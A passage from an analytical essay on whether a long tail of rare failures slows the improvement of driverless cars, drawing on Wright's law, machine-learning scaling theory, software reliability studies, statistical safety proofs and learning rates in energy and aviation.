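| 1.5 | 2.4% | 0.33 | 21% | 1,000 times | 100 times | 10 |
| 1.2 | 22% | 0.17 | 11% | 1 million times | 100,000 times | 20 |

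With a = 1.5, the learning rate is about the same as in aircraft factories. Progress looks slow mainly because a driverless car needs to cut its failure rate tenfold several times over, whereas an aircraft maker is usually happy to halve its costs. The learning rate is low by industrial standards only when a is close to 1, where the rarest types of failure account for a large share of all failures.

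In this model b is always below 1, however steep the distribution, so the learning rate cannot exceed 50%. The exponent fitted to Waymo's disengagements for 2015 to 2020 is 1.15, though its margin of error extends well below 1. The exponent for 2015 to 2025 is 0.63, which would correspond to a = 2.7.

The last column of the table depends on exponential growth in total miles. Each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of time, as in Karpathy's "march of nines", only if that growth continues at a steady rate. If Waymo instead kept driving about 51 million miles a quarter, as it did in the second quarter of 2026, its total would take more than 130 years to grow a hundredfold.

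The model also predicts that a growing fleet will have more failures even as its cars improve. If a = 2 and miles double every year, the failure rate falls by 29% a year, but the number of failures rises by 41%. A rising number of failures is therefore weak evidence that the cars are getting worse.

### How many rare failures are there?

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has made the best-known argument that test driving cannot deal with the long tail of rare failures. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first car has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, it meets each type about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car has 100,000 types, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. In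 the same billion miles, it meets only 1% of them, and fixing those improves the car from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

Koopman concluded in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail could keep any simple process of driving, failing and fixing from working. His second car is an extreme case because all its failures are equally rare. Under the power law, by contrast, there are always failures just rare enough to have gone unnoticed so far, so more driving always brings some improvement.

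The two cars start with the same failure rate. If nothing were fixed, the first would probably repeat a type of surprise within about a dozen surprises, while the second would need about 370 for an even chance of a repeat. A company can therefore learn something about its tail of rare failures by checking how often new failures resemble old ones.

A finite number of faults also limits how high the expected failure rate can be after a given number of miles. The Safety and Reliability Society's guide *Software Reliability Evaluation* describes a cautious bound on a program's reliability that depends on how many faults it had initially. One such bound follows from the model above. After n miles, a fault with rate r contributes r e^(−rn) to the failure rate on average, which is never more than 1/(en), where e is about 2.72. With N faults, the expected failure rate therefore can't exceed N/(en).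 For 100 faults and a billion miles, this bound guarantees an average of at least 27 million miles between failures. For 100,000 faults, it guarantees only 27,000 miles, far fewer than the million miles at which Koopman's second car began.

### The same curve in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers derived the same formula while trying to explain why the errors of neural networks tend to fall as a power of the amount of training data. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied a learner that memorises every example and makes an error only when it meets something new. If the frequency of the k-th most common item is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the error after n examples falls as n^(−α/(1+α)), which is n^(−(1 − 1/a)) when a = α + 1.

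Simulated data matched the prediction almost perfectly. Hutter also tested it on the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the distinct words appear only once. A power law fitted reasonably well at first, but the error eventually fell faster because the text contained a limited number of different words. A driving record could likewise follow a power law for years and then improve faster if the list of failures is finite.

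Hutter's analysis of noise also applies to driving. The learner either makes an error on the next example or doesn't, and as errors become rarer, the random variation becomes large compared with the average. Researchers can smooth the curve by repeating an experiment many times, but a car company has only one history, so its record is noisiest when its cars are most reliable.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to skills in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a network's abilities consist of separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that the network learns the most frequently used ones first. If the frequency of use follows the same power law, the loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with the exponent that Hutter found.

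They tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to work out whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of ones and zeros was odd or even. Some subtasks came up far more often than others, with a = 1.4. The network learned each one fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency. Its average error still fell smoothly, which shows that steady overall progress can consist of many abrupt gains.

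Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues found that, in models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, predictions of most words and word fragments improved at several model sizes instead of all at once. Each prediction probably depends on many skills, whereas the simple model ties each failure to one. The measured exponent for model size, 0.083, would imply that *a* is about 1.08, so cutting the loss tenfold would take roughly ten trillion times as much data. Language models have become useful with far less growth in data, so they can evidently improve quickly at the tasks people care about while their average loss falls slowly.

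The good fit of Wright's law to a driving record is also weak evidence of a long tail of rare situations, since other mechanisms can produce a power law. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* assumes a power law in how often a network uses its skills. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives one from obstacles of varying difficulty that a network must overcome during training.

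### Rare faults in ordinary software

Programmers dealt with rare failures long before driverless cars existed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the test record of a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew 11.7-fold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew only 3.65-fold. Those figures imply b = 0.53, or a = 2.1 in the simple model, so another nine would have needed about 80 times as much testing. This is one program, but Littlewood and Strigini report that they consistently found diminishing returns in their own work. Their explanation is the same as the model's, that testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first, so the remaining ones are rare.

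In a 1984 study, Edward Adams analysed design errors that customers had reported in IBM software between 1975 and 1980. According to Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, a third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. Customers could find such faults only because many machines ran the same software, much as a large fleet of cars can encounter situations that a single driver would never meet.

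Ladkin infers that testing can find the faults behind at most two thirds of failures. Littlewood and Strigini instead describe Adams's third as a share of the faults, which fits better with his own conclusion. Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive fixes came from a small number of frequently triggered defects, which users discovered early. On that reading, his study is evidence that ordinary software has a long tail of very rare faults, but also that the tail caused few of the failures. The data set is also tiny, as a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *What do we know about software reliability?* points out, though it is one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software.

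### Learning from very rare events

A programmer can often correct a fault after seeing it once, but a neural network may need many examples. Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a skill after a fixed number of examples. If that number is ten rather than one, a car needs ten times as many miles to reach any level of reliability, but b stays the same.

The slowdown is larger if rarer types of events each take more examples to learn. *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail*, by Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance technology, argues that the number of training steps needed to learn a type of event grows with the square of its rarity. If every step required new driving, b would halve, and a nine at a = 2 would take 10,000 times the miles instead of 100. A company can train on the same recording many times, so the actual slowdown should be smaller.

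Liu and Feng (2024) make a related argument in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. A network learns by calculating what parameter change would improve its performance on each example, then averaging those changes over a batch. Liu and Feng prove that if only a fraction ρ of the examples contains useful information about danger and the rest add only noise, then, under certain assumptions, the variance of the average is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the network used only the informative examples. If one example in a million is informative, the variance is at least a million times higher. They describe this growth as exponential because they measure rarity by the number of zeros in 1/ρ. The problem gets worse as the car gets safer, because it has fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

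The proof assumes that a network learns nothing about dangerous situations from ordinary driving, though Liu and Feng note that the result still holds if it learns very little. But ordinary traffic contains much information about how people and vehicles move, and in Waymo's scaling study, larger networks trained on mostly uneventful driving had fewer failures in simulation. Liu and Feng also present the absence of commercially available driverless cars as evidence of the problem, although Waymo was already selling driverless rides in several cities when the article appeared in June 2024.

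Liu and Feng also argue that the rarity of dangerous events matters, whether or not their distribution has a long tail. Koopman's first car is a counterexample, because each type of surprise is very rare but there are only 100 types, so a billion miles of driving is enough to fix them. A forecast has to account for both the rarity of each type, which makes it hard to learn, and the number of types, which determines how much learning remains.

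One remedy is to train mainly on the rare events. In a 2022 preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng explain that training on crashes alone would not be enough, because a network must also learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. In a 2024 article, they add that standard methods for unbalanced data can handle imbalances of up to about 1,000 to 1, but the imbalance in driving often exceeds a million to 1.

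Simulation can supply more examples of rare failures, but it may produce even familiar dangers at the wrong rate. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) explains that researchers calibrate models of human drivers on data with few dangerous events. Those models reproduce normal traffic well but drastically underestimate dangerous behaviour, so simulators that use them often produce unrealistic collision rates.

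### Failed fixes, new cities and a changing world

If fixes sometimes fail, progress is slower, but the learning curve keeps the same shape. If half of all fixes work, the car needs twice as many miles to reach the same reliability. At a = 2, its failure rate at any given mileage is 41% higher than it would be with perfect fixes, but each additional nine of reliability still requires a hundredfold increase in miles.

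Koopman doubts that even repeated attempts at a fix always work. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), he cites a Wired report about a school district that tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that unwanted behavior is hard to remove from end-to-end networks because engineers have to work out which training data would change it. School buses are a familiar hazard, so this failure seems to be due more to the difficulty of the fix than to the rarity of the situation.

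Fixes that introduce new faults are a more serious problem because they can stop progress altogether. Early fixes remove frequent failures, so a little damage elsewhere hardly matters. Later fixes remove failures so rare that even a small chance of introducing a common one outweighs the benefit, and the failure rate levels off. Adams concluded that, for most defects discovered after some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer was better off waiting for a problem than installing the fix in advance. Littlewood and Strigini warn that most models of software reliability leave out this risk, and that a bad fix can do unlimited harm.

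Expanding the operating area raises the failure rate, as it may have done when Waymo moved its testing to San Francisco in 2021. Suppose a company divides its miles equally among 13 cities and nothing it learns in one applies in another. At a = 2, its failure rate is then 3.6 times what it would be if it had driven all those miles in one city. If it adds cities as fast as its total mileage grows, its miles per city stay constant and its failure rate doesn't fall. In reality, much of what a company learns in one city applies in others, so the increase is smaller and temporary.

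The world also keeps changing, as cities rebuild junctions and people start riding new kinds of vehicle, so experience becomes less useful with age. A fleet of fixed size eventually stops improving, because its old experience goes out of date as fast as it gains new experience. The effect is much smaller for a fast-growing fleet, because most of its miles are recent. If all experience older than three years were useless, a company whose total miles doubled every year would lose only an eighth of its experience, and at a = 2 its failure rate would be 7% higher.

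### When one fix removes many failures

Generalisation counteracts all of these problems. If each fix removes a family of 100 similar failures instead of one, each mile counts for as much as 100 miles did before. At a = 2, that adds exactly one nine of reliability. Waymo simulates hundreds of variations on a disengagement to try to get this kind of benefit.

But this gain comes only once. If the families stay the same size, the next nine still takes 100 times the miles. The curve gets steeper only if each fix covers more failures as experience grows. If family size grew in proportion to total miles, b would double, and at a = 2 the next nine would take ten times the miles instead of 100.

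Tesla's miles per critical disengagement rose about fivefold between version 13.2.9 and version 14, which is hard to explain without either generalisation or a change of method. At a = 2, getting that improvement by fixing failures one at a time would have required 25 times the total miles, probably far more than the company's cars could have added in about a year.

Generalisation can also change the shape of the curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's memorising learner with networks that learn from data built from shared rules at several levels. These networks improve little until they have enough examples to detect the rules, and then their errors fall rapidly. Experiments with deep networks on artificial data confirmed this S-shaped curve. If driving had the same structure, a forecaster who extended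 the early, flat part of the curve would badly underestimate later progress.

Human drivers are the best evidence that a learner doesn't need to meet each rare situation in advance. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours, or about 3,000 miles at 30 miles per hour. Koopman describes seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. He slowed down because something looked wrong, then realised that the dog was straining against a leash too thin to see. He had no rule for invisible leashes, but slowing down when a scene looks odd protects a driver from many hazards. However, people bring years of other experience to their first driving lesson, so 3,000 miles understates how much experience they needed.

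Koopman expects machines to lack this sort of common sense for a long time, and thinks that handling enough rare cases to operate safely without remote staff is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. Part of his argument is hard to test, because he defines an edge case as anything underrepresented in the training data and says that any car that makes a mistake without an equipment defect must have met one. Every software error then belongs to the long tail, including a failure to stop for a school bus, so no driving record could count against the long-tail explanation.

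### Proving that a car is safe

Even after engineers have fixed enough failures, they may not be able to show it. In 2016 RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were as safe as human drivers. If deaths happen at random at a rate R per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−Rn). For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than R, that chance must be 5% or less:

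n = ln(20)/R ≈ 3/R

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million.

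Lower standards of proof require fewer miles. *Driverless Future* calculates that 67 million miles without a death would give 50% confidence. It argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. That would change the requirement by only about a tenth. Showing that driverless cars are better than human drivers takes far more driving. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND estimated that proving a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. The paper criticises this estimate for using a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes another method.

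These distances seemed out of reach at the time. In Fortune (2016), Susan Paddock, who co-wrote the RAND study, said that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Ten years later, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel. It carried passengers for most of that distance, so it did not have to pay for the miles as a separate test. But when it opened its Phoenix service in 2020, it drove only 74,000 driverless miles there that year, so it must have relied on other evidence that its cars were unlikely to kill anyone.

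Littlewood and Strigini show that if someone starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours. After such a test, confidence in a million hours of safe operation has to come almost entirely from what the person believed beforehand, such as trust in the design. A regulator without that trust may restrict a fleet until it has driven more miles, but the restriction slows how quickly the fleet gains experience.

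More frequent harms are much easier to measure. RAND puts the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that a self-driving car was no worse than human drivers. This is why Waymo's record became informative about injuries years before it could support any conclusion about deaths.

Software updates complicate all of these calculations, which assume that the car stays the same throughout the test. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo would need 16 months to drive 275 million miles on a single version. An AI agent that works on a computer can undergo the same kind of test much faster. It must complete about 3,000 tasks without a failure to show 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence, but thousands of copies can attempt them at once, provided the tasks resemble real work and someone can check the results.

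## Which features of a technology predict slow improvement?

If a long tail of rare failures slows a technology's improvement, technologies with longer tails should have lower learning rates. No published study appears to have tested this. Researchers have instead studied features that are easier to measure, and found that technologies tend to improve slowly when a change to one part forces changes to many others, when each unit is very large, or when some part of the cost never falls. Commercial aviation comes closest to providing a long record of rare failures. It has become safer at a fairly steady pace for half a century, but each tenfold reduction in its failure rate has taken about 30 years.

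### How much learning rates differ

The usual range of learning rates, a 5% to 40% fall in cost per doubling of experience, goes back to a 1984 review by Dutton and Thomas. At 40%, experience has to grow about 2.6-fold to halve the cost, and at 5% it has to grow about 12,000-fold. Way and colleagues add that minerals and fossil fuels mostly have a learning exponent near zero, so their costs show no lasting fall.

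Singh and colleagues estimated yearly improvement rates for 1,757 technologies covering 97% of American patents. They had direct measurements for only about 30. Among those, the best predictor of improvement rate was how central a technology's patents were in the patent citation network, so they used that relationship to estimate the rest. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% a year for software that manages client-server networks. Most of the fastest technologies were software. But hardly anyone has measured software's performance over long periods, so the software estimates assume that it follows the same pattern as the technologies with good data.

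A yearly rate of improvement also depends on both the learning exponent and how fast experience grows. Lafond and colleagues report the two separately for 51 products. Some of these products appear below, with their logarithmic rates converted to percentages.

| Product | Learning rate | Yearly growth in cumulative production | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 83% | 0.7% | 2% |
| Hard disks | 47% | 84% | 45% |
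| Transistors | 44% | 79% | 39% |
| DRAM memory chips | 38% | 89% | 36% |
| Solar modules | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Laser diodes | 17% | 128% | 25% |
| Primary aluminium | 13% | 10% | 2% |
| Wind turbines | 5% | 43% | 4% |

Milk has one of the highest learning rates in the data and one of the slowest yearly improvements, because farmers had already produced so much of it. Its learning rate is also unreliable, since it depends heavily on an estimate of how much milk they produced before the data begin. (For milk, the last column is a gain in performance instead of a fall in cost.)

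Hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes had the fastest yearly cost falls of all 51 products. Their learning rates ranged from 17% to 47%, but cumulative production grew faster for all four than for any other product. This growth may be partly a result of their falling prices, since people buy more chips when chips get cheaper.

### How well learning curves forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested forecasts for 53 technologies. They took a few years of cost data, projected the average yearly change forward, and compared the projection with what happened. Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk, in which each year brings the average change plus a random shock that never fades. For a forecast τ years ahead that uses m past yearly changes, the variance of the error is

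K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The τ term adds up the shocks still to come, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend.

Solar modules have a volatility K of about 0.15. A ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes therefore has a standard error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forty yearly changes would reduce that to 1.7, and even perfect knowledge of the trend would reduce it only to 1.6. Actual errors are somewhat larger because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond scaled the errors for each technology's volatility and found that one distribution described all of them fairly well. This let them estimate a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Experts had done much worse with American nuclear power, forecasting costs about three times too low for several decades.

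The same formula shows that Waymo's early record supported only weak conclusions. The yearly changes in its miles per disengagement from 2015 to 2020 give a K of about 0.54, so a forecast for 2025 would have had a standard error of a factor of 5.5. Extending the yearly trend to 2025 would have given about 720,000 miles per disengagement, almost 40 times the actual figure. With so few data, an error that large, about two standard errors, should happen roughly one time in ten.

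These tests show how well an existing trend continues. They are weaker evidence that a new technology will have such a trend, because all 53 technologies had a record of significant improvement. Most of the data also came from published learning curves, and researchers probably publish fewer of these for products that never got cheaper.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from experience. A lower price can increase production, which creates the same correlation between price and production as learning would. Companies that expect to sell more may also spend more on research, and some technologies have improved a great deal with little production. In Lafond and colleagues' tests, Wright's law made only slightly better forecasts than a simple time trend, even with the true figures for future production.

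Whether a forecast is based on time or on cumulative production matters most when growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if its cost keeps falling at the same yearly rate. But at their current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Under Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, that slowdown raises the 2050 forecast to between $12 and $15. Growth in Waymo's total mileage has also slowed, so a forecast of Waymo's reliability depends on whether it is based on time or on mileage.

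### Why connected parts slow improvement

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, proposed a reason why learning exponents differ. They model a technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost. Changing one part affects d parts in total, counting itself. For example, a new camera in a driverless car might also require changes to the network that recognises objects and to the program that uses its output, so d would be 3. Improvement then happens by trial and error:

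1. Designers pick a part at random.
2. They identify the d parts that a change to it would affect.
3. They draw a new cost for each of those parts at random.
4. They keep the change if the new costs add up to less than the old ones, and otherwise discard it.

Suppose changing a part affects only that part's cost, and each attempt to improve it produces a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the starting cost. When a part costs 10% of what it did at the start, one attempt in ten lowers the cost, on average by half. At 5%, only one in twenty does. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, so after t attempts cost has fallen in proportion to 1/t, which is Wright's law with b = 1.

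If each change affects three parts, their three new costs must add up to less than the three old ones. When all three are at 10% of their starting cost, about one attempt in 220 succeeds. At 5%, about one in 1,800 does. Halving the cost now makes success eight times rarer instead of twice as rare. The general result is

b = 1/(γ d*)

Here d* is the design complexity, which equals d if every part affects the same number of parts. The other term, γ, measures how hard it is to improve a single part. The chance of finding a cost below c is proportional to c^γ, so a larger γ makes very cheap versions harder to find.

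| γ d* | Learning exponent b | Learning rate | Growth in attempts for a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 | 0.50 | 29% | 100 times |
| 3 | 0.33 | 21% | 1,000 times |
| 5 | 0.20 | 13% | 100,000 times |

The row for γ d* = 3 gives about the learning rate that aircraft makers observed, and it has the same exponent as the rare-failure model with a = 1.5. A driving record with b = 0.33 could therefore come from a long tail of rare situations or from software in which each change disturbs two other parts, and we can't tell which from the curve alone.

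The number of parts doesn't affect b in this model. A machine with a thousand parts takes longer to start improving than one with ten, but it eventually follows the same power law if its parts are no more connected. The model also works for any measure that adds up across the parts. Failures per mile roughly add up this way, so the model could describe reliability as well as cost.

In real designs, some parts are more connected than others. Suppose designers can improve six of a machine's parts through changes that affect only one or two parts, but every change that improves the seventh part affects four. The machine's cost falls quickly at first, but later the seventh part accounts for almost all the cost that remains. Because of this bottleneck, d* is 4 however simple the rest of the machine is, and with γ = 1 the exponent drops towards 1/4.

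A single bottleneck also makes progress uneven. In McNerney and colleagues' simulations of a similar design, the cost stayed almost flat for long periods, then dropped sharply when a change to the slowest part succeeded. When four parts were equally slow, their drops averaged out to a smoother curve. A long flat stretch is therefore weak evidence that a technology has stopped improving. Tesla's sudden gain with version 14 fits this pattern, though it could have other causes.

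The model leaves out a lot of what engineers do. Its designers try changes at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts. It also keeps the connections between parts fixed, whereas real engineers often redesign a product so that they can alter one part without touching the others. Such redesigns would lower d* and make the learning curve steeper. The biggest obstacle to testing the model is that nobody has a good independent measure of γ.

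Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, tested the main prediction on 27 technologies. They counted six words, including "prevent", "fail" and "overcome", in the 100 most-cited patents for each technology, on the theory that inventors use such words when parts interfere with one another. Technologies whose patents used fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the annual improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56 (p = 0.002), which means the inverse count explains about 31% of the variation in improvement rates.

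The word count is a crude measure of complexity. MRI scanners had one of the lowest counts, yet Basnet and Magee give an MRI machine as an example of a complex product. Inventors may also write more about failures and disadvantages in any field where progress is difficult, for whatever reason. The study is reasonable evidence that complexity matters, but it can't show how much a given reduction in complexity would speed up a technology's improvement.

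### Complexity, customisation and size

Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt reached a similar conclusion about clean energy. In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), they reviewed published learning rates and attributed the differences to design complexity and how much customising each installation needs. They compared 12 technologies, according to IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university.

Roberts interviewed both researchers in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?* Schmidt judges a technology's complexity by whether upgrading one component means changing many others. A phone can take a larger battery of the same voltage without other changes, but a wind turbine given only longer blades would eventually fall apart. Solar panels are simple and look much the same everywhere, while nuclear plants are complex and builders adapt each one to its site.

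Complexity and customisation can make experience accumulate more slowly, as well as lowering the learning rate. Solar manufacturers can try a new idea on the next batch, but nuclear plant designers have to wait for the next plant. If several countries each build one or two plants and share little, none of them gains much experience.

This evidence depends on how Malhotra and Schmidt classified each technology, and they call for a more systematic and replicable way to measure complexity and customisation. People who already know the costs can easily see solar panels as simple and nuclear plants as complex.

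Complexity in the manufacturing process may instead speed up improvement. Schmidt told Roberts that early results from newer research suggested that high learning rates require a fairly complex manufacturing process. Making a solar module takes hundreds of steps, each of which someone can improve, whereas making a stone axe takes only a few. *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024) found a similar pattern in lithium-ion batteries, where more complex processes, such as cell assembly, had higher learning rates than simple ones, such as making metal foil. But the paper leaves a precise definition of complexity to later work. All of its component learning rates were also below the 21% for whole battery cells, so something else must also have lowered prices.

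These findings are compatible with the design-complexity model. More steps give engineers more places to look for savings, and slow them down only if changing one step disrupts the others.

Unit size has a clearer relationship with learning, at least in energy. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared technologies whose units range from tiny devices to power stations. Smaller units went with higher learning rates, and size accounted for 33% of the variation. Part of that could have come from economies of scale, because a company can cut the cost per megawatt by building larger units. Wilson and colleagues therefore recalculated the learning rates per doubling of the number of units, with the effect of unit size removed. Size still accounted for 33% of the variation, though the statistical evidence was weaker (p = 0.025 instead of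 0.0007).

Smaller energy technologies also tend to have far fewer parts, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of complexity in these data. The difference matters for driverless cars because they are small units that factories can make in large numbers, which should help them improve quickly, but changes to their sensors or software can affect much of the system. In the same data, ordinary cars spread unusually slowly for such a small technology, which Wilson and colleagues attribute to the roads and social changes that cars required.

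### Costs that rise or stop falling

Nuclear power is the best-known exception to the idea that costs fall with experience. Farmer and Lafond show that electricity from new American nuclear plants generally became two to three times as expensive after the first commercial plant opened in 1956. Over almost the same period, the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330. Nuclear power's learning rate is well below zero, one of the lowest in Wilson and colleagues' data.

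Nuclear plants are large, complex and customised, so they fit all of the explanations above and can't show which one matters most. Some of the increase in their cost may also have paid for better safety. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, similarly found that the cost of building American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970, then rose until 1990, partly because new plants had to control their pollution. On a cost curve, that rise looks like a failure to learn, although the newer plants were doing something that earlier ones did not. Waymo's disengagement figures have a similar problem, because they got worse when the company took on harder streets.

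Coal power also shows how a cost that does not fall can limit improvement. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. By 1960 the average was more than ten times higher, but it then stayed at 32% to 34% for about half a century. The price of coal fluctuated for 130 years with no long-term trend. McNerney and colleagues conclude that even if construction costs fell again, the price of coal would eventually set a floor under the cost of coal-fired electricity.

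A fixed cost can be easy to miss at first. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $10 never falls, while the rest falls by 20% with each doubling of experience. The first doubling cuts the total by 18%, which looks like an ordinary learning curve. After ten doublings the product costs just under $20, half of it fixed, and the next doubling saves only 10%. Crashes that other drivers cause could similarly set a minimum crash rate for driverless cars.

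The cost of wind power seems to be approaching a floor. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of building solar and wind farms into the main equipment and everything else, such as installation and permits. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of a wind farm have not fallen. They therefore expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to level off near $35.

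The solar figures are evidence against the view that costs fall slowly when work is customised. Installers have to adapt a solar farm to its site and get permits for it, as they do for a wind farm, yet the cost of this work fell about as fast as the price of standardised solar modules. Customisation may slow learning without preventing it, and something else must explain the difference between wind and solar.

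### Fifty years of safer flying

Costs are only an indirect guide to reliability. Commercial aviation's record is more relevant because fatal crashes are rare and have many causes. MIT professor Arnold Barnett measures the risk as passenger deaths per boarding worldwide. The figures below come from MIT News and its summary of an AFP report. The last column converts the change in risk between the midpoints of successive periods into years per nine.

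| Period | Boardings per death | Years per nine since the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | – |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 30 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 42 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 32 |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 21 |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 31 |

Over the whole record, the risk of death in aviation halved about every nine years, or fell tenfold about every 30 years. Waymo's disengagement rate fell tenfold about every eight years between 2015 and 2025. Progress in driving was therefore fast compared with aviation, a technology that few people would say failed to arrive. This does not mean that driving is an easier problem, because disengagements are far more common and less serious than deaths.

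If the long-tail explanation is right, each improvement should need more experience than the last, but aviation's yearly progress has shown no clear slowdown. Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) quotes Barnett as saying that the pace "has not slackened at all", even though further gains become harder to achieve. Growing air traffic could explain the steady pace, because airlines gain experience faster when they fly more. The exponent b is the time total experience takes to double, divided by the nine years the risk takes to halve. If total boardings doubled every 12 years, for instance, b would be about 1.3 and each doubling would cut the risk by 60%, which would mean that aviation learns quickly from experience that grows slowly.

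The global average also combines countries with very different death rates. The safest group, which included the United States, the European Union, China and Japan, had one death per 33.1 million boardings in 2008–2017, a quarter of the global risk. Some of the global improvement may therefore have come from countries adopting methods the safest ones already used, which is easier than discovering new ones. A single crash can kill hundreds of people, so the change between any two periods depends heavily on chance.

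Airlines were already a large industry when flying was about 40 times riskier than it is now. A long tail of rare failures delays a technology's arrival only if people refuse to use it until most of those failures are fixed.

### The missing test of long tails

A direct test of the long-tail explanation would need failure records from many technologies, sorted by cause. Researchers could then estimate what share of each technology's failures comes from rare causes and check whether technologies with larger shares improve more slowly. Companies seldom publish such detailed records, and none of the studies above includes this test.

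The closest available comparison is about construction budgets. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) uses data on cost overruns for 11,011 projects of 23 types. It argues that projects made from identical small units, such as solar cells, have limited and predictable overruns, while other projects sometimes have extreme ones.

| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
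|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |

Among power generation technologies, solar has the smallest tail of cost overruns and the fastest fall in cost, wind comes next, and nuclear has the largest tail and rising costs. But this compares only four technologies, and the solar tail comes from a single project that went more than 50% over budget. Solar and nuclear also differ in size, complexity and customisation, any of which could explain both their overruns and their learning rates.

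IT does not fit the pattern. More than four fifths of IT projects stayed below a 50% overrun, so a minority with very large overruns must have raised the average to 73%. Yet software technologies had the fastest estimated improvement in Singh and colleagues' data. A field can apparently improve quickly even if some of its projects have extreme overruns, although a project overrun differs from a rare failure in a finished product.

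We can use these comparisons to guess which technologies will improve slowly, but not to determine how much of the delay in driverless cars came from rare situations.

| Feature | Effect on improvement | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slow growth of experience | Slower each year | Strong as a correlation across 51 products; how much experience causes is disputed |
| A part of the cost or failure rate that cannot fall | Progress levels off | Strong; follows from arithmetic and appears in coal and wind power |
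| Changes to one part affect many others | Slower | Moderate; a clear model and a 0.56 correlation across 27 technologies, with a crude measure |
| Large units | Slower | Moderate, for energy only; hard to separate from complexity |
| Customisation for each site | Slower | Weak; depends on judgement, and solar installation is a counterexample |
| Many steps in manufacturing | Faster, if the steps are independent | Weak; early results from batteries and solar power |
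| Standards that become stricter | Costs rise or fall more slowly | Moderate for coal plants; little tested elsewhere |
| A long tail of rare failures | Slower for each unit of experience | Good in theory; untested across technologies, and aviation shows no clear slowdown per year |

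## How fast does frontier AI improve when reliability is counted?

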